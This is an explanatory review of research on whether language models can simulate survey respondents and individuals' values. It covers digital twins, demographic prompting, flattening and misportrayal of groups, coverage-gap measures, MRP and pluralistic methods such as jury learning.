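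For example, one outcome was a rating of how much participants felt a lack of control. With background facts only, the correlation was 0.105 and the accuracy 0.892. With the full set of answers, the correlation rose to 0.555 but the accuracy only to 0.907. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model given only their background predicts 3 for both. A model given more information predicts 3 and 5. Each prediction is still one point off, so accuracy is the same, but the second model's predictions correctly show which person feels less in control.

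Accuracy can change little even without such a constant error. The average error on this outcome fell from 10.8% of the scale to 9.3%, a reduction of about 14%. That is close to the reduction of about 16% we would expect when the correlation rises from 0.105 to 0.555, if answers follow a bell curve and the predictor makes the best use of what it knows. The improvement looks tiny because most answers were already near the guess that background facts supported, and because the accuracy formula divides the error by the whole range of the scale.

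The right measure depends on the use. A company that wants to contact the customers most likely to object to a new policy needs to rank them correctly, which correlation measures. An assistant that tells a hospital what a patient would have chosen needs to predict the choice itself. Background facts supported neither use well for the average outcome in this study, since a correlation of 0.145 explains only about 2% of the variance.

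Newer models made little difference. Peng and colleagues repeated the study with GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 they had trained on the participants' earlier data. The original GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off did best, raising the twins' average correlation to 0.232.

### When extra attributes make predictions worse

Researchers have tested whether a fuller description of a person improves or worsens a model's predictions. They used annotators, people who label texts as toxic or polite, for example. Developers often train AI systems on these labels. In the tests, the model reads the same text as an annotator and predicts the label that a person with given attributes would choose.

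*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested five open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on every combination of the demographic attributes available in five collections of texts labelled for toxicity, sentiment, politeness, offensiveness and emotion. Agreement with the annotators was generally highest with one to three attributes or none, and never highest with all of them.

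Attributes helped most often on the toxicity task. Mistral's agreement with annotators rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave their political affiliation and whether they were LGBTQ, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no attributes. Stating the annotator's race reduced Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252, and DeepSeek's from 0.244 to 0.101. The effect of the same attribute also varied between models. On emotion, stating the annotator's age raised Mistral's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points, but Gemma and DeepSeek did worse with every demographic prompt.

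The method is somewhat biased towards small sets of attributes. Eight attributes can form 28 pairs but only one full set, and the best of 28 results will tend to be higher than a single result by luck alone. But luck can't fully explain why agreement usually peaked with fewer than four attributes, because it would favour sets of four most, since there are 70 of them.

If models really do predict worse with the full set of attributes, they are misusing some of them. A prompt with eight attributes includes everything in a prompt with two of them, so a predictor that ignored the unhelpful attributes would do at least as well with eight. Kamruzzaman and colleagues also found no reliable relationship between how strongly an attribute was related to the human labels and how much it helped a model. This is weaker evidence of misuse, because each task had only five to nine attributes to compare and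 larger models might behave differently.

Earlier studies suggest that annotators' attributes are weak predictors of their labels. Hu and Collier analysed ten sets of labels and found that facts about the annotators explained at most 10.6% of the variance in any set. The texts explained much more, and between about 25% and 70% of the variance was explained by neither the texts nor the recorded facts. When they added these facts to prompts for six models, including GPT-4, predictions improved only modestly on average and sometimes became worse.

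Training a model on annotators' labels doesn't necessarily teach it about groups either. Wang cites Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained this way improved mainly by learning the habits of individual annotators rather than those of demographic groups. A model can learn these individual habits only for people whose labels it has seen.

### Weak signal and unused signal

These poor results have two possible causes. One is weak signal, meaning that the attributes are too loosely related to the answer for anybody to predict it well from them. The other is unused signal, meaning that the attributes contain more predictive information than the language model uses. The language model's score alone doesn't show which is the cause. To find out, researchers can fit an ordinary statistical model to real people's attributes and answers, then test both models on the same task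 with other people. The statistical model's score shows roughly how much signal there is, and the gap between the two scores shows how much of it the language model leaves unused.

Hu and Collier made such a comparison with 21 questions from the 2012 American election survey. They paired each question with each of two sets of facts about 600 respondents, which gave 42 cases where the facts ranged from very weak to very strong predictors of the answer. Prediction was strongest for the presidential vote, where the recorded facts, which included attitudes as well as demographics, explained 72% of the variance in the full survey. Across the 42 cases, one of the best models with 70 billion parameters captured about 81% of the variance that regression could explain. But where regression could explain less than 10% of the variance, the model often captured none.

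That pattern may explain why simulated voters look convincing and simulated values do not. GPT-3 succeeded on a question whose answer could be predicted very well from the details it was given, and it captured most of that signal. The signal in Wang's questions was weak, and the models captured almost none of it. In Wang's regression, the five variables explained about 4.4% of the variance within countries. The models' correlation of 0.028 corresponds to less than 0.1%, roughly a fiftieth as much. Naming the ends of the scales raised this to about a seventh of the regression's figure.

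Chen and colleagues' results also show both failures. On US attitudes, regression predicted 62.2% of answers correctly and the best language model 58.9%, so about three percentage points of signal went unused. On values, at least 11 points went unused. The statistical models also made most of the remaining errors. Some of those errors occur because people answer inconsistently, and the rest because people who share the same attributes differ from each other.

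Regression may underestimate how well the attributes can predict answers, because it can miss the effects of combinations of attributes, and Wang's version used only five variables when the profiles had 20. A better statistical model might predict more accurately, which would make the language models look worse and the attributes slightly more informative. Combinations seem to add little when predicting American votes, but nobody has shown this for most of the questions in these studies. The Columbia study cannot separate the two failures, because it compared its twins with other versions of the same language model, not with a statistical model fitted to the participants' answers.

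Developers can help a model use more of the information that demographic attributes carry about a person. Labelling the scales, averaging several runs, giving fewer attributes, using a larger model and training on real survey answers have each helped in at least some cases, or plausibly would. None of these methods can make the attributes themselves more informative. If a model used the European attributes as well as Wang's regression did, it would correctly guess which side of the national average a person falls on about 57% of the time, up from about 51%.

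## Do simulated respondents exaggerate group differences and hide disagreement within groups?

Researchers who use silicon samples often want to learn about groups, and can tolerate poor predictions of individuals if the group results are accurate. This requires the right average and the right amount of disagreement within each simulated group. An error in either can make two groups look further apart than they are.

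Membership explains about 4% of the variance between the two groups that differ by 0.4 standard deviations. A simulation might get both averages right while its respondents differ from their group's average only half as much as real people do. The gap would then be 0.8 of the simulated standard deviation, and membership would appear to explain 14% of the variance. If every simulated respondent gave exactly the group's average answer, membership would appear to explain all of it. A chart of the group averages would look correct in both cases.

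The best guesses about individuals vary less than people do, so low variation isn't always a fault in predictions about individuals. But it makes those guesses a bad simulated population.

### Gaps that grow and gaps that shrink

Pew Research Center tested whether digital twins, AI-simulated respondents built from profile information, could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that they estimated the public mood poorly and made more errors about some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that they tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The problems were mainly with politics and current affairs, according to Sky TG24's *L'Ai può sostituire gli intervistati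 nei sondaggi?* (2026).

A simulation that overstates agreement within a group could be especially harmful if an assistant relies on it. If a simulation put the share of very religious Americans who call physician-assisted death wrong at 95%, instead of Leppert's 59%, the assistant's best guess would still be that the religious 68-year-old calls it wrong, and that guess would be right just as often. But the assistant would expect to be wrong 5% of the time instead of 41%, so it would have little reason to ask what the person thinks.

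*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* found the opposite error. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, built the strongest synthetic polling system it could for the study. The system reproduced the broad pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions, but on other questions it pulled groups towards an even split. Its errors were 10.4 to 13.8 percentage points within parties and 6.6 points overall. The overall error is probably lower because errors about Democrats and Republicans partly cancel out when both groups move towards the middle.

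Verasight and Pew both have an interest in showing that polls still need human respondents. Pew Research Center says it interviews only real people and has both ethical and scientific objections to replacing them. This shared interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but it can't explain why one organization found that the simulated gaps between groups were too large and the other found that they were too small.

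In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models understated differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, which suggests that both errors are common. They also rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Two models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. On specific questions, the models tended to erase differences in people's reported experiences, such as access to services, and to exaggerate differences by education, sex and race.

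Ratto also found that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than using the survey's average for every group. This doesn't show by itself that the models had the differences between groups wrong. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another support a policy. Guessing 50% for both is off by five points each time. A model that estimates 60% and 70% is off by 15 points each time, even though it has the gap exactly right. The finding about which groups differ most is better evidence that the models had the differences wrong.

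One simple distortion can make some gaps grow and others shrink. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their output is. Lowering it makes likely answers likelier still. If the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5, a share p on a question with two answers becomes

p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

The table applies this to three pairs of groups. The first is Leppert's very religious respondents and everyone else, assuming, as before, that four in ten adults are very religious.

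| Real shares | Real gap | Shares after sharpening | Gap after sharpening | Gap if everyone gives their group's likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% and 19% | 40 points | 67% and 5% | 62 points | 100 points |
| 55% and 45% | 10 points | 60% and 40% | 20 points | 100 points |
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | 99% and 94% | 5 points | 0 points |

Sharpening widens the gap between groups whose majorities are on opposite sides, and narrows it when both groups strongly favour the same answer. Disagreement within each group falls in every row, so sharpening could produce both of Pew's findings and some of the compression Ratto saw. It can't explain Verasight's result, because it moves groups away from an even split. A better explanation would be that the model gives too little weight to respondents' party.

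### Misportrayal and flattening

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson distinguish two ways a model can fail to simulate a group. A model misportrays a group if it answers as outsiders imagine the members would, rather than as the members do. It flattens a group if its answers vary less than the members' own. They found both failures in four language models, in studies with 3,200 people and 16 demographic identities. A test for one failure may miss the other, because flattened answers can still have the right average and misportrayed answers can vary as much as the real ones.

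These problems persist even when a model is given more information about each person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* lists five distortions in the answers of the Columbia twins: stereotyping (leaning too heavily on a person's background), insufficient individuation (twins resembling one another too much), representation bias, ideological bias and hyper-rationality. The first two are consistent with the finding that hundreds of extra answers barely improved the twins' accuracy.

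### Comparing whole respondents

A simulation can match the real share of people giving each answer to every question and still consist of people unlike anyone real. If half of a population answers yes to all four questions on a survey and the other half answers no to all four, a simulation can reproduce those shares by drawing each answer separately, with a 50% chance of yes. But only one in eight of the simulated people would give the same answer to all four questions, as every real person does.

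Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure of this problem called the respondent coverage gap. They took 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey (2,594 respondents) and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies (5,453 respondents). They chose groups defined by up to eight attributes, such as women in their thirties, and had each model simulate 100 people per group. The model answered one question at a time, and each prompt included up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers.

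Each person's 100 answers then mark a point, as two coordinates mark a point on a map. The distance between two people is their average difference across the questions both of them answered. For every real person in a group, Kumagae and Kaneko found the nearest simulated person. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, which only the worst-matched 5% of people exceed, because they wanted to know whom the simulation leaves out. Real people also differ from one another, so the last step is to divide by the same figure for real people:

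coverage gap = D(real person to nearest simulated person) ÷ D(real person to nearest other real person)

where D is the 95th percentile of the distances. A value of 1 means that the simulated group covers the real one as well as a second sample of real people would. Kumagae and Kaneko checked this by replacing the simulated people with other real respondents, and got 1.001 on the values survey and 1.000 on the election survey.

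Kumagae and Kaneko also measured the reverse distance, from each simulated person to the nearest real one, and divided it by the same denominator as before to get the off-support ratio. A ratio above 1 means that some simulated people are unusually far from any real person. If the ratio is below 1 while the coverage gap is above 1, the simulated people cluster near some of the real ones and leave others out, which Kumagae and Kaneko call contraction.

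| Source of the simulated people | Coverage gap, values survey | Off-support ratio, values survey | Coverage gap, election survey | Off-support ratio, election survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.272 | 0.994 | 1.370 | 1.173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 0.840 | 1.353 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 0.992 | 1.347 | 1.213 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 0.793 | 1.332 | 0.942 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.013 | 1.346 | 1.144 |
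| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 0.722 | 1.277 | 0.853 |
| Independent draws from the true shares | 1.158 | 0.989 | 1.250 | 1.078 |
| Mixture of two types of respondent | 1.105 | 0.959 | 1.143 | 0.950 |
| Statistical model of paired answers | 1.041 | 0.946 | 1.091 | 0.976 |

All six language models did worse than independent draws, which match the share of people who give each answer to a question but ignore any connection between one person's answers. The Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces how strongly each pair of answers goes together, came closest to real people. It still differed slightly from them, so getting every pair right does not guarantee realistic sets of answers.

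The statistical methods need real survey answers, as does the demographic lookup table that Chen and colleagues used. Kumagae and Kaneko also gave these methods an advantage by testing them on the same respondents used to fit them.

Disagreement disappears in only some of the models. Answers from Llama, Gemma and Gemini varied too little on both surveys, and Llama's off-support ratio of 0.722 on the values survey is the lowest in the table. On the election survey, the other three models instead produced voters with combinations of answers unlike those of real voters. These three models might seem better to someone who looked only at how much the answers varied.

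Kumagae and Kaneko link contraction to flattening and to the reduced variance that Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found in ChatGPT's answers in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*. They also link off-support respondents to misportrayal, but this link is looser because an odd combination of answers need not resemble an outsider's idea of the group.

Older measures can miss all this. One compares how answers to different questions correlate across groups. On the values survey, independent draws scored 0.994, almost as high as the 0.995 that two halves of the real sample scored against each other. Kumagae and Kaneko proved that shuffling the answers among a group's members, one question at a time, leaves this score unchanged, even though it scrambles each simulated person's combination of answers.

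Both surveys in this test covered only US residents, and most of the models were fairly small.

### Unequal accuracy across groups

Ratto found that, across all questions, models were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), another Verasight study, used older OpenAI models and found errors of about 8 points for subgroups. The error reached 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Donald Trump.

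*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large survey of American voters, and found that the models were less accurate for people with uncommon combinations of attributes, such as Black Republicans. A Black Republican's race and party suggest different answers to many questions, so a model that relies too much on either will be wrong. Simulation seems most attractive for these groups because ordinary surveys include so few of their members.

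That scarcity makes the errors harder to measure. Suppose a survey includes 100 people from a group and half of them support a policy. The standard error is five points, so even a simulation that matched the group perfectly would miss the survey's figure by about four points on average. Part of the extra error for small groups could therefore be sampling error in the survey. A sample of 100 is too small to measure a four-point error reliably, but chance is unlikely to explain a 15-point error.

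Pew's results suggest that disadvantage isn't the only reason accuracy differs between groups. Republicans are about as numerous as Democrats, and a great deal of text records their opinions. A political lean in the models, the fourth Columbia distortion, would therefore explain errors about Republicans better than a shortage of text would, though it wouldn't explain errors about people without work.

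### Four proposed causes

One proposed cause is that outsiders write much of the text about some groups. Most people don't state their age, race or religion when they write, so a phrase such as "a blind man" appears much more often in descriptions of blind people than in a blind man's own opinions about taxes. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson give this as a reason for misportrayal, and their comparison of models with both group members and outsiders supports it directly. Ratto's results also fit this explanation. Outsiders may know that graduates have a reputation for certain opinions, but they are less likely to know how hard it is for people on low incomes to get a service. Simulated respondents would then exaggerate how much opinions differ by education and erase differences by income in access to services.

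Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson trace flattening to the way training rewards likely answers. This explanation is less convincing for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. Suppose that 59% of the texts by religious people call assisted death wrong, and the model gives that answer a probability q. Its average penalty is

−[0.59 × log q + 0.41 × log(1 − q)]

which is lowest when q is 0.59. A model that always expected "wrong" would receive a huge penalty whenever a text said otherwise, so this training favours keeping the disagreement. However, if the text gives no sign of who wrote it, the best prediction is a blend of everyone's views. That could make groups too similar to one another, as in Verasight's results, without making the members of each group too similar.

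Training on people's ratings, which comes later, gives a stronger reason for narrow answers. If raters prefer one answer 59% of the time, and the model gives it with probability q, the share of ratings it wins is

0.59q + 0.41(1 − q)

This keeps rising until q reaches 1, so the model does best by always giving the more popular answer. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits the effect. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) states the resulting problem in its title. A model may be able to describe a 59 to 41 split in opinion and still fail to answer in those proportions. The best test would compare the same model before and after this stage. Kumagae and Kaneko tested models in the form users normally receive, so their results can't separate the effects of the two stages.

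The prompt may also contribute to the problem. Someone answering a survey about taxes may not be thinking about being 68 or religious. A demographic prompt mentions those facts and almost nothing else, which implies that they matter to the answer. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warn that identity prompts can treat an identity as if it determined what a person thinks.

Most of the evidence here shows that the way a prompt is written has too much influence on the answers. Shor and colleagues found that listing the same facts in a different order could shift overall results by ten percentage points or more. Reordering adds no information about anybody, so a model that combined the facts properly would barely respond to it. Bisbee and colleagues found that small changes in wording altered the distribution of ChatGPT's answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over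 three months. But these results don't show that the facts a prompt makes prominent always push answers towards a stereotype.

### What the repairs achieved

Raising the temperature does not fix the problem, so sharpening is only part of it. Kumagae and Kaneko varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5, and the coverage gap changed by at most 0.033 within any model, while the off-support ratio rose with temperature. More randomness therefore produced more varied simulated people, but many of them were no closer to the real people the simulation had missed.

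Giving the model all of a simulated person's earlier answers, instead of up to three, reduced the coverage gap for all six models on both surveys. In two of the twelve cases, Gemma on the values survey and Llama on the election survey, the gap became significantly smaller than that of independent draws. This suggests that some of the unrealistic combinations arose because the model lacked some of the person's earlier answers. None of the six models matched the statistical model of paired answers.

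Stronger models and longer reasoning helped a little. GPT-5.4 had a smaller coverage gap than GPT-5.4-nano on both surveys, while Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on the smaller Gemini model only on the election survey. On that survey, both stronger models, and GPT-5.4-nano with reasoning set to high, had coverage gaps 0.004 to 0.016 below that of independent draws. But stronger models and more reasoning also moved the simulated people towards typical profiles. With more reasoning about what a religious 68-year-old would say, for example, a model may well settle on the answers most typical of that group. Verasight likewise found that newer models and more simulated respondents did not solve its problems.

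Generating more simulated people should help any simulation, since a larger set is more likely to include someone similar to a given real person. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, independent draws reached a coverage gap of 1.003 on the values survey. The three language models tested at that size still had gaps between 1.09 and 1.13. If the trend continued, the models would need roughly 500,000 to 700,000 simulated people per group to reach 1.

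The remaining repair is calibration, which changes simulated answers until each answer to a question is as common as it is among real respondents. This lowered the coverage gap to 1.126–1.150 on values and 1.178–1.232 on the election survey. It removed 29% to 50% of each model's excess over 1, and every model then did better than independent draws. The simulated answers must therefore contain some correct information about which answers go together. The rest of the gap comes from combining answers wrongly, which calibration can't repair.

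Calibration requires knowing the true share of each group that gives each answer to every question, and a researcher who knows that has usually run the survey already. It could still help someone who has only a survey's published tables and wants a rough idea of the individual answers behind them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested fixes that change only how people use a trained model, and these reduced misportrayal and flattening but did not eliminate them.

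## When does group information improve a pluralistic system?

Even when a group attribute predicts an individual's values poorly, it can help a system describe a whole population. It can also provide a first guess about a user when nothing else is known, and it can reveal that a system is applying the majority's values to everyone. These are the best arguments for using group attributes, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

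### How errors cancel in an average

Suppose a model predicts how strongly each of 1,000 residents of a county objects to assisted death, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its predictions are typically 25 points off, some too high and others too low. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel when we average the predictions, and the estimate for the county is typically off by only 25/√1000, or about 0.8 points. The model would then describe the county accurately, even though its predictions are too inaccurate to use for advising one resident.

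Averaging can't remove an error that the predictions share. If the model also places everybody 5 points too high, the county's average will be about 5 points too high, however many residents it covers. For n people, the two kinds of error combine roughly like this:

(error of the average)² ≈ (shared error)² + (individual error)² ÷ n

GPT-3's simulated voters showed both effects, with errors that nearly cancelled out in 2012 but leaned towards Trump in 2020.

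### Estimating opinion in small places

Pollsters rely on averaging when they estimate opinion in a state or constituency where a national survey reached few people. Their standard method is multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP. The tutorial *Introduction to MRP* applies it to a survey that asked Americans whether employers should be able to decline to cover abortions in insurance plans. It divides the population by state, age, gender, ethnicity and education into 50 × 6 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 12,000 cells. The sample has only 5,000 people, so most cells are empty.

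The regression step estimates opinion in every cell from what the survey shows about each attribute and some combinations of attributes. If few members of a group answered, it pulls the group's estimate towards the overall average. In the simplest version of this pooling, for answers that follow a bell curve,

estimate = w × group's own average + (1 − w) × overall average, with w = n ÷ (n + k)

where n is the number of respondents in the group and k is the variance within groups divided by the variance between them. If group membership explains about 4% of the variance, as in the earlier worked example, k is 25. A group with 10 respondents then gets a weight of 29% on its own average, and a group with 1,000 gets 98%. The tutorial imagines a survey that reached only ten Hispanic people, none of whom agreed with the statement. An ordinary regression would conclude that no Hispanic person agrees,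 while the multilevel model would conclude only that agreement is probably lower among them.

The poststratification step weights each cell by its share of the population. One cell in the tutorial's census table is the 23,948 white men in Alabama aged 18 to 29 who did not finish high school. Adding up the weighted estimates for Alabama's cells gives an estimate for the state. Silicon samples use the same sum, but MRP's estimates come from real respondents.

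Lax and Phillips (2009), in *How Should We Estimate Public Opinion in The States?*, compared MRP with sorting the respondents of national surveys by state. They used more than 100 surveys on gay rights and data from the 1988 presidential election, and found that both methods work well under optimal conditions. MRP is most attractive for a state such as Vermont, where a national survey reaches few people, because it also uses information from similar people in other states. Its estimate for each cell is a share, so it doesn't require predicting what any particular Vermonter thinks.

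MRP does require the number of people in each cell. Marbach (2026) explains in *Bounding MrP* that privacy rules often prevent census offices from publishing such detailed tables for small areas, and that censuses rarely record party identification, one of the best predictors of opinion. Many researchers estimate the missing counts by assuming that attributes are independent. Suppose half of a district is over 60 and half is very religious, and that 80% of people who are both object to assisted death, compared with 30% of everyone else. If age and religion are independent, a quarter of the district is both, and 42.5% of all residents object. But the published totals also fit a district where nobody is both and 30% object, or one where all the older people are religious and 55% object.

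Marbach's method gives this whole range instead of a single figure. For Swiss referendums, the ranges were narrow enough to distinguish areas with higher and lower support, so the independence assumption mattered little there. It can matter much more when particular combinations of attributes have strong effects, as in this example.

### Simulating a population with and without demographics

Wu and colleagues built Demographic Pluralism for cases without a survey. It always uses age and gender, and a language model selects which of education, religion and ethnicity are also relevant to the question. The method lists every combination of the chosen attributes and drops implausible ones. For each remaining group, a model writes a persona and then several different perspectives that people in the group might hold. Each perspective yields a probability for every answer option. The method averages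 these probabilities within each group and then across groups.

Wu and colleagues compared Demographic Pluralism with their main baseline, Modular Pluralism, which trains separate models on texts from broad communities and averages their predictions. They tested both on 28,763 pairs of countries and survey questions, and separately on health-related questions. They measured the distance between predicted and real answer shares, where 0 means identical. Demographic Pluralism reduced this distance by 8.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model and the questions. With Qwen3-14B on the full set, for example, the distance was 0.337 for Modular Pluralism and 0.276 for Demographic Pluralism. Simply asking the same model how people in the country would answer gave 0.408.

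Much of the gain came from allowing for disagreement within groups. On the full set, limiting each group to one perspective worsened the results more than removing the demographic information did. On the health questions, using the same attributes for every question worsened the results most. Removing the demographic information usually made the results worse too.

Giving every group the same weight worked slightly better overall than weighting groups by their estimated size. This casts some doubt on the idea that the method works by reproducing the make-up of a population. If the predictions for each group were accurate, the correct population shares should give the best total. Part of the problem may be that the estimated shares rely on the independence assumption. Wu and colleagues also found that groups with larger weights tended to have larger errors.

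They checked whether the good results for countries came only from errors cancelling out, by comparing simulated groups with respondents who fit the same descriptions in two large surveys. In the version they tested, the distance between simulated and real answers was 0.267 for these groups and 0.211 for whole countries. Some errors probably cancel, although small samples of real respondents would also make the groups look worse. Using several perspectives instead of one reduced the distance by about 30% for groups and 33% for countries, so the improvement does not come only from averaging. These figures all describe how a group's answers are distributed and don't support a guess about an individual user.

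Matching a population may not require demographic profiles. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) generate up to 300 artificial respondents who differ in traits such as ideology and disposition. The system keeps adding respondents of the kinds that produce the most varied answers. A regression then weights the respondents so that their combined answers match the real population's answers to some of a survey's questions. The researchers test whether the same weights also work for the survey's other questions.

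In 14 American surveys, the average squared error on those other questions was 0.014, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points for each answer option. Personas based on US census data had an average squared error of 0.029, or about 17 points, even though the researchers weighted them with the same regression. In one survey, taking a simple average of the artificial respondents instead of weighting them made the error almost four times as large.

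In another experiment, artificial respondents created for the United States and reweighted to fit answers from Hong Kong matched the Hong Kong population better on average than respondents created for Hong Kong. But those created for Hong Kong more often did better on questions where the two populations differ most.

Wang, Khoo and Wang propose the score of their method, Prompts to Proxies, as a benchmark that any method using demographic data should have to beat. In a test by Wu and colleagues covering 19 countries, Demographic Pluralism beat it with all four models. The smallest gap was 0.279 against 0.290. The models were fairly small, however, and Prompts to Proxies tends to do worse with small models. The two methods also suit different situations, because Prompts to Proxies needs real answers from the target population to set its weights.

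### Fourteen Senate races

Most of these tests use surveys that a language model may have been trained on material about. Predicting a future election avoids this problem. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports such a test on 14 competitive US Senate races in November 2026. The company drew 1,000 personas per state from a poststratification table of 21 million cells, adjusted to fit the 2024 election result and current party identification. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. Verasight finalized the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same time.

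| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical miss on the margin between the parties (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The formula for averages explains why using 1,000 personas per state did not make the forecasts accurate. The shared lean of 5.7 points accounts for almost half of the synthetic forecasts' squared error (5.7² ÷ 8.3²), and adding personas would not reduce that lean. With each method's average lean removed, the typical miss would have been about 6.0 points for the synthetic respondents and 5.1 for the polls.

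The synthetic respondents mostly got the direction of differences between demographic groups right but understated their size. They were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Verasight's commercial interest in human surveys could bias this test too, and 14 races are too few for one extra correct winner to mean much. Still, the company tested its own system, and a firm that wanted to sell synthetic polls would have had to explain the same errors.

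A second 2026 forecast erred in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave simulated voters detailed biographies, memories of events and news to read, then used MRP to turn their answers into an estimate for the House elections. The estimate put Democrats 18.7 points ahead, compared with 8.7 points in the polling average. This ten-point gap is measured against polls rather than the election result, so the real error was smaller if the House polls also leaned Republican. Both systems used poststratification, which could not correct either forecast because accurate weights don't fix wrong answers within the cells.

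Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes forecasts from measurements. A forecaster may use any model that works and doesn't have to talk to people, but a measurement of public opinion has to be connected to something that exists in the public. By that standard, a system could predict every Senate race correctly from demographics and past results without having measured what voters thought.

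### A first guess about a new user

The pooling formula also applies to a new user if the user replaces the group and the group replaces the population. Then n is the number of relevant answers the user has given, and k is the noise in one answer divided by the variance among the group's members. In the polling example k was 25, because people within a group differ far more than the groups do. For a user, k is much smaller, about 0.56 if answers have a reliability of 0.64, so the system should stop relying on the group average after very few answers.

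The next table applies this to two groups whose averages are 0.4 standard deviations apart. Errors are in standard deviations, and all the answers concern the value the system is trying to predict.

| Answers the user has given | Weight on the group's average | Typical error, using the group | Typical error, ignoring the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.000 | 1.020 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.600 | 0.604 |
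| 2 | 22% | 0.469 | 0.471 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.318 | 0.319 |

A weak prior based on a person's group therefore improves predictions slightly, but one noisy answer from the person improves them far more. The prior matters most when a system has to act and cannot ask, as with patients who can no longer decide for themselves. It also helps more when the group attribute is a stronger predictor, as religious commitment is of views on assisted death.

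Zhu and colleagues trained models to make this kind of first guess from people's World Values Survey profiles, after discarding cases where people with the same profile disagreed. Their method, DVMap, has the model reason about how a person's attributes might relate to the question before answering, and training rewards it when its answer matches the real one. DVMap raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 44.3% to 47.9%, while training on each profile's majority answer, without discarding the disagreements, reached 46.5%. A larger DVMap model scored 48.6%, compared with 48.5% for GPT-4o and 45.1% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

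These figures measure whether the model gives a person's actual answer, so they are more relevant to a single user than the Demographic Pluralism figures. But the test cases came from the same filtered data, which excluded people known to disagree with someone of the same profile. DVMap's accuracy on a question fell sharply as disagreement about it rose (r = −0.857), so the model did best on questions where giving everyone the most popular answer could also work well. Zhu and colleagues compared DVMap only with other language models, and say that their profiles describe social roles rather than individuals with their own experiences.

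*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested what demographics add when a system also has some information about a person's values. The study took 480 World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and divided each person's answers into 13 areas, such as religion, migration and economic values. A language model told to act as a sociological expert summarised the person's views in each area. Another summary covered demographics. A model then used all the summaries to answer the survey as that person. An answer counted as correct if it fell within the same broad range as the real one.

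| Information about the person's values | With demographics | Without demographics |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 areas | 90.78% | 90.54% |
| The area in question withheld | 57.4% | 54.8% |

In the first row, the summaries already contained the answers the model had to reproduce, so demographics could add almost nothing. In the second, the model had to predict, for example, a person's religious views from their views on everything else, and demographics added 2.6 percentage points. In this harder test, ExpertIVS as a whole scored 5.3 points higher than an earlier method that lists a person's answers as plain statements.

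This is good evidence for using demographics as a fallback when a system has no direct evidence about a value. It does not show how well demographics would work alone, because the model still knew the person's views in the other 12 areas. A gain of 2.6 points also does not justify letting a demographic attribute override a view the user has stated.

### Whose values a system follows if it ignores groups

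A system that doesn't use group attributes can still favour some groups. Suppose 12% of annotators belong to a group that finds a certain phrase insulting, and nobody else does. If five random annotators label each comment containing the phrase and the majority decides, the label will be "insulting" only about 1.4% of the time. A classifier trained on these labels learns that the phrase is harmless, and its developer can't tell from the labels that almost everyone in one group disagrees.

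*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) measured this problem in 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five annotators. A conventional classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, missed an annotator's rating by 0.90 points on average. Its average error was 0.87 for white annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators.

Their alternative lets a developer choose a jury's composition. The developer might reserve six of the twelve seats for women, or four for Black annotators when a comment concerns race. The system fills each seat with an annotator from the data who fits the description, and predicts how that person would rate the new comment. It averages the twelve predictions, repeats the process with many other juries of the same composition, and reports the median result. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's composition that would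 reverse the decision.

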